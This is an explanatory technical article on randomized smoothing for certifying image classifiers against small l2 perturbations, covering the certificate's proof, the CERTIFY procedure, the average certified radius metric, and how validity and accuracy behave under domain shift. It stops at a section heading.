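# Certified robustness from randomized smoothing when the image domain changes

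## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into a second classifier whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the pixels. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary neural network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. A short formula uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the original image can change without changing that answer, and a larger majority guarantees the answer against larger changes. The method places no conditions on the network's design or size, which is largely why it was the first to give guarantees of this kind on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

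Researchers usually test these guarantees on the same kind of images they used to train the network. In use, classifiers also receive other kinds, such as drawings when the training set contained photographs, roads in fog, or tissue slides from a different hospital. Researchers disagree about how much certified robustness remains after such a change, and part of the disagreement concerns what the certificate covers and how people compute and average it.

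### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a classifier label it differently. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) reproduce the best-known example, in which faint noise added to a picture of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon, although a person sees no difference. They define an altered image x′ as an adversarial example for x if x′ is within a small distance ε of x and the classifier gives the two images different labels.

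Randomized smoothing measures distance with the l2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixel values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of l2 size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. This comparison comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which gave the method its present form. An ImageNet picture, at the resolution networks usually receive, has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), so the same perturbation spread evenly over all of them changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

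There are two ways to defend a classifier against such attacks. Empirical defences try to make attacks fail in practice. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the programmer searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training set. But nobody can tell whether the resulting network is robust or whether the attackers did not search well enough. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many published heuristic defences. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) gives the same history as the reason for wanting proofs.

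For each image, a certified defence provides a region around it in which the prediction provably does not change. Before smoothing, people obtained such proofs by analysing the network itself. Exact methods translate the network into a logical or integer-programming problem to determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. In 2019 they could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods scale better but sometimes fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Neither had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis because its proof uses only the network's predictions on noisy images.

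### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The starting point is any classifier f, called the base classifier. For an image x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise corrupts x:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The researcher fixes σ, the noise level, in advance and uses the same value for every image.

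The guarantees below apply only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may be as easy to fool as any other network, and anyone who deploys f alone, without the noise and the vote, has no guarantee.

Let A be the winning class, pA the probability that f assigns A to a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns A for every perturbed image x + δ whose perturbation δ has an l2 norm below

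R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33. All the other classes together cannot have more probability than A leaves over, so pB is at most 1 − pA. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius, which is the one most studies report:

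R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The certified radius R is large when the noise level is high and the vote is nearly unanimous, and it shrinks to zero as the majority falls to one half. The formula depends on f only through its votes around x. It does not use the true label, so R measures how far from x the prediction stays constant, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Two earlier guarantees for the same construction understate how robust g is. Lecuyer and colleagues, who trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, derived theirs using inequalities from differential privacy. Li and colleagues then improved the bound with tools from information theory. The bound of Cohen and colleagues is tight, in a sense that the proof makes clear.

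### Why the certificate holds

Suppose there are two classes, and let δ be a fixed perturbation. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and f assigns A to at least a share pA of that cloud. The noisy copies of the perturbed image form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. To prove that g still predicts A, we must show that f assigns A to more than half of the shifted cloud.

Only f's vote on the first cloud is known, so the proof considers the worst f consistent with that vote, which is the one that returns A on the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud. This f returns A on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second, until they make up the required share pA of the first cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z has the form exp(aδᵀz + b) with a positive constant a, so it depends only on how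 far z lies in the direction of δ and increases with that distance. The worst f therefore divides the space with a plane at right angles to δ and returns A everywhere on the side opposite the direction of δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart, justifies this step.

The rest is arithmetic. For the region behind the plane to contain exactly a share pA of the first cloud, the plane must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards the plane by ‖δ‖, the l2 size of δ, leaves A with the share

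Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst-case vote for A stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This threshold is the certified radius, the distance from the image to the closest decision boundary consistent with the vote. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.90, for example, a perturbation of size 0.2 could reduce the vote for A from 90% to about 68.5% at worst, and one of about 0.32 could reduce it to 50%.

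With more than two classes, the argument applies once to A and once to any rival. A keeps at least the share above, a rival rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ reaches the R of the theorem. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same result. It shows that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. Since A's score can fall at that rate while the rival's rises at the same rate, the gap between them closes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which is where the factor σ/2 comes from.

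The flat-plane classifier is a possible f, so for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier has the same votes at x but a smoothed version that changes its answer. The radius is tight in the sense that no formula can certify a larger one from the votes alone. This does not mean that a real network fails just outside R. If f is a linear two-class classifier, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than that distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which g gives the same answer everywhere on the line, yet the certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius can therefore result from a divided vote even when the prediction is not fragile.

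### Certifying one image

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. A computer can only estimate it by sampling noisy copies of the image and counting how the network classifies them, so the practical certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, runs as follows with their usual settings.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
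2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class. The second sample has to be fresh, since a class picked for doing well in a sample will look too strong in that same sample.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard exact interval for proportions. The settings allow a failure probability α of 0.001, so that in at most one run in a thousand does the bound come out above the true pA.
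4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.25. If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower bound on pA is 0.99 and the radius is about 0.58. If about 90,300 do, the bound is 0.90 and the radius is about 0.32.

| Lower bound on pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
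|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | abstains |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 copies agree) | 3.81 | 0.95 |

The last row gives the largest radius that can be certified. If f gave the answer A to every possible image, pA would be 1 and the true radius infinite, but a finite sample cannot establish that. After n unanimous votes the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This limit is about 3.8σ for the usual 100,000 copies, about 4.35σ for a million and about 2.5σ for a thousand. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also calculates the limit for 100,000 copies, giving 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1. Radii from studies with different noise levels or sample sizes should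 therefore be compared with care, since the largest may reflect this limit more than the network.

At σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet-sized picture has an l2 norm of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest perturbation the procedure can certify. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the attacker's small change. They also point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable, which makes up for image size not appearing in the formula.

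Replacing pB with 1 − pA reduces the certified radius only slightly when most of the votes that A loses go to one rival, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical, but reduces it more when those votes are spread across many classes. At σ = 0.25, if the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the two-class formula would give a radius of about 0.19 and the simple one 0.06. If the top class has 40% and the runner-up 10%, the two-class formula would still give 0.13, while the simple one would give no certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) examines why so few people use the two-class formula. The formula needs bounds that hold for all classes at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of classes (a thousand for ImageNet), which widens every interval. The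 paper combines the rarely chosen classes into one group, so that the probability is divided by only a handful of groups.

Certification is slow. On a single graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image from ImageNet and 15 seconds per image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. That is about 15 hours for the 500 ImageNet test images they certified. Predicting the radius with a second network is much faster but does not provide a proof. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius exceeded the one obtained by sampling on roughly a fifth of the test images.

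Finding g's answer without a radius takes far fewer copies. A companion procedure, PREDICT, takes the vote and abstains unless the leading class is ahead of the second by more than chance would explain. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, gave the right answer for 65% of the pictures and abstained on 12%. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can still cause abstentions inside the certified radius, because a perturbation slightly smaller than R can bring the vote so close to an even split that PREDICT will often abstain, even though g's true answer is still A.

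### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but it is of little use if f cannot recognize noisy images, and an ordinary network usually cannot. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, a sample of Gaussian noise almost never falls near the centre of the distribution, so at moderate noise levels, noisy photographs and clean ones form practically separate populations. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its predictions vary across noisy copies of the same image, and g then abstains or certifies tiny radii.

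The simplest fix is Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues adopted from Lecuyer and colleagues. It adds fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to every training image, and training otherwise proceeds as usual with the correct labels. The method takes little extra effort and researchers still use it as the baseline for comparison, although g's accuracy on clean images falls as σ rises.

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, combines the noise with adversarial training. At each step, it uses a few noisy copies of an image to estimate the smoothed classifier g, searches for a perturbation that fools this estimate, and trains f on noisy versions of the perturbed image. On ImageNet, the share of test images that g classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Adversarial training against f alone gave noticeably worse certificates. The certification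 procedure is unchanged, so the proof does not depend on how strong the training attacks were.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), short for "maximizing the certified radius", trains the network without adversarial attacks. It replaces the vote count, which has no usable gradient, with an average of the network's class probabilities. This gives a radius that training can increase directly, which MACER does only for images that the smoothed network already classifies correctly. Training on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 took 118 hours, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv, and produced slightly larger radii on average.

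*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) introduces a penalty for differences between f's predictions on noisy copies of the same image. The penalty needs only two copies per image and can also be added to SmoothAdv.

Randomized smoothing can also use a network trained without noise. In denoised smoothing, a separate program, the denoiser, removes the noise from each copy before the network classifies it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies with the denoiser and network together as f.

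### From one image to a test set

Each certified radius applies to a single image, so researchers evaluate a classifier by certifying a whole test set. They report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Images on which the procedure abstains count against the classifier. At r = 0, certified accuracy equals the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on images without adversarial perturbation. The reported numbers are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Among 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues show that correcting for this makes a negligible difference.

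The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over all test images, with wrong predictions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so it summarizes that curve in one number. The figures below are for the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained with Gaussian augmentation; Zhai and colleagues added the ACR values.

| Noise level σ | Smoothed clean accuracy (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | ACR |
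|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.470 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0.720 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 0.863 |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1.0, however robust the classifier is. The table also shows that more noise can raise ACR even when accuracy is low, since the classifier with the highest ACR gets fewer than half of the clean test images right.

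Some studies average the radius over correctly classified images only, which gives a larger number. For the first row of the table, the average would be about 0.70 instead of 0.47, because it would exclude the one-third of images that g misclassifies. This average can stay the same even when accuracy falls sharply.

Sun and colleagues object to ACR even in its standard form. Because Φ⁻¹ grows so steeply near 1, raising pA on an easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising a hard image from 0 to 0.76. In their example, there are two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the images and all its noisy copies agree. Another is right on every image with 90% of the votes. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 copies the second classifier has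 the higher ACR, and with 200 or more the constant classifier does again.

The bias has affected practice. Sun and colleagues compared SmoothAdv, consistency regularization and other methods with plain Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10. The newer methods pushed more images towards unanimous votes, but also left more images with almost no votes for the correct class. Sun and colleagues then reached a record ACR on the same dataset by modifying Gaussian training, and one of their changes was to discard the hard training images. This is good evidence that a higher ACR does not by itself mean a better classifier. Certified accuracy at several radii is harder to inflate in this way, because doing worse on hard images lowers it at the small radii.

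### The method in 2025 and 2026

Randomized smoothing was still among the leading certified defences in 2025, according to Delattre and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues call the 2019 CERTIFY procedure the most widely used way to compute the certificates. The main complaint is that the certified robustness is well below the robustness that classifiers show against actual attacks. Better confidence intervals can reduce the part of this gap that comes from cautious statistics. Delattre and colleagues address the rest by also using a limit on how fast the output of f changes near the image. The tightness result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the votes are the only information available about f.

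Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise level, reasoning that some pixels matter more to the classification than others. They report relative gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. However, the certified region is wider in directions with more noise and narrower in directions with less, and the simplest l2 guarantee that follows from it depends on the smallest noise level of any pixel. These gains are therefore hard to compare with the radii of the ordinary method.

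The theorem is easy to misapply when engineers alter the voting. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote, such as those the network is unsure about. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for A. Putting 0.90 into the formula would be wrong, because the theorem controls the share of all copies that are both retained and classified as A, here 9%, and the share retained can itself change as the image changes. In one of their worked examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. They also found verified label changes inside the radii claimed for a published filter. They give certificates that are valid for filtered votes, the most general of which uses the shares of all copies.

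All of this work concerns single images. Jin and colleagues note that little research addresses certified robustness across the entire input distribution. They bound a smoothed classifier's error, within a certified radius, on new images from the same distribution as the training set.

That last condition fails when the domain changes. Supervised learning relies on the assumption that training images and later images come from one distribution, and Anderson and colleagues call it distribution shift when they do not. Their example is a system that learns in a simulator, because real data are too expensive to collect, and then has to work in the real world. The source domain is the kind of images a model was trained on, here the simulated ones, and the target domain is the different kind it is tested on. Domain generalization is stricter, because researchers train a model on several source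 domains at once and test it on a target domain it has never seen, with no fine-tuning on that domain.

To measure certified robustness under such a shift, a researcher keeps f and σ unchanged, runs CERTIFY on labelled images from the target domain, and compares the certified accuracy or ACR with the figure for the source domain.

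## What a change of domain can and cannot alter in a certificate

The certificates that CERTIFY issues on those target images are as valid as the ones it issues on source images. An engineer could train f on photographs and still rely on the radius computed for g on a pencil sketch, an X-ray or random static. A change of domain can make g's prediction wrong or the radius small without making the radius invalid. The exceptions come from methods that depart from the standard procedure.

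### A guarantee about one image at a time

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a function f and a point x, and assumes nothing about the training set or the distribution of images. The only randomness it needs is Gaussian noise, which the person running the procedure adds and whose distribution they therefore know exactly. The worst-case argument covers every function consistent with the vote over noisy copies of x, including a network trained without sketches, however erratically that network behaves near a sketch.

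The statistical step carries over for the same reason. CERTIFY estimates the vote separately for each image, and its 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise drawn for that image, so the image doesn't have to resemble any other. At σ = 0.25, if the lower bound on the top class's share of the votes is 99% for both a photograph and a sketch, both have a certified radius of 0.58.

Unlike the certificate, the error bound of Jin and colleagues covers new images only if they come from the training distribution. Guarantees about accuracy over a whole shifted distribution differ from both and need assumptions about the shift.

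### A constant answer can be a wrong one

The radius does not depend on the true label, so g's mistakes receive certificates too. If g labels a sketch of a dog "horse" with 99% of the votes, the certificate guarantees that g gives the same label to every image within 0.58 of the sketch.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base a critique of the whole field on this point. They argue that a certified radius only bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. Researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the prediction at the centre is correct. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75. It certifies every image with a radius of 0.17 at σ = 0.25, although its accuracy is low and its certificates are uninformative. An adversarial example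 can also be certified if the attacker has pushed the image far enough into the wrong class. Such radii may tend to be small, but no theorem guarantees this.

In a published experiment, researchers know the true labels and can exclude wrong predictions that have certificates, but nobody can do this when the model is in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) shows how common these certified mistakes are even without a change of domain. For ImageNet test images, it reports both the certified ratio, which is the share of images with at least a given certified radius whether the prediction is right or wrong, and the certified accuracy. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

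| Classifier (σ = 0.5) | Radius | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| | 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Larger vision transformer with a denoiser | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| | 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

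On these source images, predictions with a larger radius are more likely to be correct, but radius and correctness are only loosely related. The transformer has higher certified accuracy at every radius, but also a higher share of certified mistakes. The theorem does not guarantee that the relationship between radius and correctness will hold when the domain changes.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but think the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other precautions. They want people to present certificates as assurances tied to particular threat models, perturbation sizes and data distributions. For randomized smoothing, the threat model and perturbation size are limits on the certificate itself, while the data distribution is a limit on statistics computed from many certificates, such as certified accuracy, which can change completely from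 one domain to another.

A change of domain can also alter what a radius means in practice. Cullen and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge risk from an l2 radius of 2 on an unfamiliar dataset, since all the images might lie within that distance of one another, or no two images might be that close. A radius of 0.5 is equally valid for a faint line drawing and a high-contrast photograph, but it need not protect them equally against changes that matter.

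### What unlabelled images can show

CERTIFY does not use labels, so unlabelled target images are enough to compute the predicted class and radius for each image, the abstention rate and the certified ratio. Certified accuracy requires labels because it counts only correct predictions.

The certified ratio is still useful, because certified accuracy can never exceed it. Suppose the ResNet-50 in the table had a certified ratio of 30% at radius 0.5 on a set of target images. Its certified accuracy there would be at most 30%, compared with 47.6% on the source images, so an engineer could tell without labelling anything that it had fallen by at least 17.6 percentage points. But if the ratio stayed at 54.7%, the engineer couldn't rule out a loss, since certified accuracy could be anywhere between zero and 54.7%.

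### Wrong predictions and weaker votes

A domain shift can either make g choose the wrong class or leave the right class in the lead with a smaller share of the votes, pA. A drop in pA from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the certified radius by almost half. If pA is one half or less, CERTIFY abstains, even if the right class still has more votes than any other.

The two-class formula could avoid some of these abstentions. Delattre and colleagues note that it helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. A domain shift that scatters the votes would have an effect similar to that of high noise.

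The average certified radius combines both kinds of harm in one number, and a short derivation separates them. Suppose there are n test images, of which g classifies m correctly, and let Rᵢ be the radius at image i. Because wrong predictions count as zero,

ACR = (1/n) × (sum of Rᵢ over correct predictions) = (m/n) × (1/m) × (sum of Rᵢ over correct predictions).

The first factor, m/n, is the clean accuracy of g, with abstentions counted as errors. The rest is the mean radius among correct predictions. Thus

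ACR = (accuracy of g) × (mean radius among correct predictions).

Accuracy and the mean radius among correct predictions can move in opposite directions even within one domain. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.7% and an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.562 for Gaussian augmentation, which implies a mean radius of 0.82 among correct predictions. Their modified training, designed to inflate ACR, has an accuracy of 59.3% and an ACR of 0.760, which implies a mean radius of 1.28.

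In an invented example of domain shift, the smoothed classifier g is first tested on 1,000 source images. It gets 600 easy ones right with a radius of 0.7 each and 200 hard ones right with a radius of 0.3 each. It gets the other 200 wrong, with a mean radius of 0.2. When all 1,000 images are redrawn in the style of the target domain, the radii of the easy images fall to 0.6, g misclassifies all the hard ones, and the 400 wrong predictions have a mean radius of 0.4.

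| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of g | 80% | 60% |
| Mean radius among correct predictions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ACR | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Mean radius over all predictions, right or wrong | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every image that g used to classify correctly has lost some or all of its certified radius, and ACR has fallen by a quarter. The mean radius among correct predictions is still 0.60, because the images with small radii have dropped out of the average, so reporting only this mean would hide the loss. The mean over all predictions, the only figure in the table that needs no labels, is also unchanged.

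A comparison across domains should therefore give both factors, or certified accuracy at several radii. Sun and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution over the test images of pA, the share of an image's noisy copies that f classifies correctly. Plotting this for both the source and target domains would show how many images fall below one half and how far the others move towards it. They suggest using about 100,000 noisy copies per image for an accurate plot.

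### The shift is far larger than the certified ball

People sometimes take "certifiably robust" to mean that a classifier can cope with the new domain itself. A photograph's certificate covers only the images within R of that photograph, and a change of domain moves an image much further. Suppose the same scene drawn as a sketch, or photographed in fog, differs from the original by 0.2 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. The l2 distance between the two pictures is

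0.2 × √150,528 ≈ 0.2 × 388 ≈ 78.

If 0.2 is only the average difference, the distance is at least 78, because squaring gives larger differences extra weight. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can be at most about 3.8σ, so a radius of 78 would require a σ of about 20, or twenty times the whole range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, with 3,072 values, and the same average difference gives a distance of at least 11, which is also much too large to certify.

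Even a change too small to count as a new domain can be too large for a certificate to cover. Brightening every value of the larger picture by one step out of 255 moves it by about 1.5 in l2 distance. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting a certificate from one distance measure to another. By this rule, an l2 radius of 0.95 covers a change to all the values at once only up to about 0.0024 per value, or 0.6 of a brightness step. They also note that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of position.

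A source image's certificate therefore gives no information about its counterpart in the target domain, which needs its own certificate. When researchers report that certified robustness carries over, they mean that g also gives correct answers with large majorities at the new points. Whether it does depends on what f learned, and only experiments can establish this.

### Methods whose validity depends on the data

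The argument that a certificate is valid on any image depends on counting votes over real noisy copies of that image and using the same f and σ throughout its neighbourhood. Some newer methods drop some of these conditions to save time or to adapt to new images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. The method runs the clean image through the network once and uses a linear formula to approximate how noise would change the network's internal features. It combines this with a training-set estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights to get an approximate Gaussian distribution over the class scores. It then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The method draws 100,000 samples from the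 Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses a lower confidence bound on that share as pA in σΦ⁻¹(pA). Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8.

Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves the formal guarantee. However, the confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and f's actual votes. Their theorem bounds part of that difference, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, when the scores vary little. The procedure does not subtract even this part from pA. The straight-line formula assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of about 28.

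Their own comparison suggests that the difference is large. They took networks trained without noise and certified them on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Ordinary smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and 0% at radius 1.0, while the new method gave 85.4% and 75.2%. Both sets of figures are meant to describe how such a network votes on noisy images, but only those from ordinary smoothing come from counting the votes. The new method's figures cannot be valid certificates for g as Cohen and colleagues define it. They are not valid certificates for the approximate classifier either, because the method builds a new approximation for every image and the theorem requires one fixed function.

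This problem exists before any change of domain, and a shift could make it worse. The last-layer estimate comes from training images, and the approximation weakens as the scores become more variable. Lin and colleagues report no tests on shifted images. The network that predicts radii in *Accelerated Smoothing* has a similar weakness. Its predictions were too large on about a fifth of ordinary test images, by roughly 30% on average, and nothing limits the error on other kinds of image.

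Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for individual images. Their proxy certificate replaces the compute-intensive certificate at one chosen radius with a quick test. The engineer collects a few hundred unlabelled images, the calibration set, and runs ordinary randomized smoothing on each. The engineer then sets a threshold on the network's confidence, high enough that noisy copies of uncertified images rarely exceed it. The program draws one noisy copy of each new image and approves the prediction if the confidence is above the threshold.

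The guarantee limits false approvals, where the program approves a prediction that a perturbation has changed. With the usual setting, it falsely approves at most 5% of images on average, whatever perturbations within the chosen radius r an attacker applies. To keep this limit on attacked images, the threshold has to meet a stricter target on the clean calibration images, given by the smoothing formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7%. With these values on ImageNet, the program approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. The certification step needed one pass through the network instead of 1,950, although choosing the label took another 50.

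The 5% is an average over calibration sets, clean test images and noise, so the rate can be higher for a particular class or with an unlucky calibration set. It is also a share of all images, so if the program approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without exceeding the limit. Like the ordinary certificate, it concerns whether predictions change, not whether they are correct.

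The limit holds only if the clean test images are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that both come from the same pool in no particular order. If an engineer calibrates on photographs and deploys the system on sketches, the limit is no longer guaranteed. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the guarantee "does not extend to individual inputs, classes, or shifted distributions". They suggest recalibrating on a few recent images from the new domain, which requires no labels and works because the underlying, computationally intensive certificate is valid on every image.

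Adapting the classifier to new images can also invalidate the proof. If an engineer chooses σ separately for each image, for example using less noise for faint drawings, a perturbed image may receive a different σ from the original. In that case, the radius computed at the original no longer applies. Sun and colleagues remark that early methods of this kind usually broke the proof but that more recent ones are sound. Hong and colleagues defend choosing noise for each input on the grounds that the noise depends on the clean image and not on the perturbation. But a deployed classifier receives only the possibly perturbed image and cannot separate the clean image from the perturbation. Choosing one σ in advance for the whole target domain avoids this problem.

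The same difficulty arises when a network's output for one image depends on the rest of the batch, the group of images it processes together. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using a mean and a variance that normally stay fixed after training. A common way to adapt a network to a new domain is to recompute both from each batch of test images. If the batch consists of noisy copies of x, perturbing x changes every copy, which changes the mean and variance and therefore f itself. The proof then no longer applies, because it compares the votes of a single f on noisy copies of x and noisy copies of the perturbed image. The Clopper-Pearson bound also requires independent votes, and these votes depend on one another. If the batch contains other people's images, an attacker may be able to change the answer for x without changing x.

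The theorem allows f to be random, so it would still hold if each noisy copy went through the network with a fresh set of other images drawn independently of x. It is simpler to compute the mean and variance once from unlabelled target images, freeze them, and then run CERTIFY. The adapted network is then a fixed f, and its certificates are valid on any image.

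## The case that much of the certified robustness carries over: drawings, photographs and hospital slides

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on this question in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022). They trained classifiers on several kinds of image, certified them on a kind absent from training, and found that "a considerable portion of the certified robustness" remained. They published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, with new accuracy figures but the same main results on certification.

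### Three styles for training and a fourth for testing

The main test by Alhamoud and colleagues uses PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Every style has the same categories, so a change of domain affects how the objects look but not the possible labels. The researchers held out each style in turn, trained on the other three, and averaged the results over the four splits. In this domain generalization setup, they did no fine-tuning on the held-out style and used only images from the three training styles to choose which version of the network to keep.

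The base classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it further on noisy source images from PACS, minimizing the average error over all of them. They used none of the special techniques for helping networks cope with new domains, so those techniques cannot explain any robustness that carried over. They then certified the smoothed classifier with the usual settings, including 100,000 noisy copies per image.

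The results are two curves of certified accuracy against radius, one for the source domains and one for the target. At each radius, a curve gives the best certified accuracy achieved with any of the tested noise levels σ. No single classifier has such a curve, because an engineer must fix σ before deployment.

Taking the best noise level separately in each domain can also make the loss look smaller than it would be in use. Suppose that at radius 0.5, a classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 70% on source images and 50% on target images, while one with σ = 0.5 has 66% and 55%. Curves drawn from the best result in each domain would be at 70% and 55%, a gap of 15 percentage points. An engineer with only source images would choose σ = 0.25 and lose 20 points. The gap between the curves can never exceed the gap for the noise level that is best on source images, because the target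 curve is at least as high as the target accuracy at that noise level.

The choice of curve probably doesn't explain the whole finding. Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted each noise level separately and report that wherever certified accuracy was reasonable on the source images, it carried over to the target images.

### A fall of about 6%

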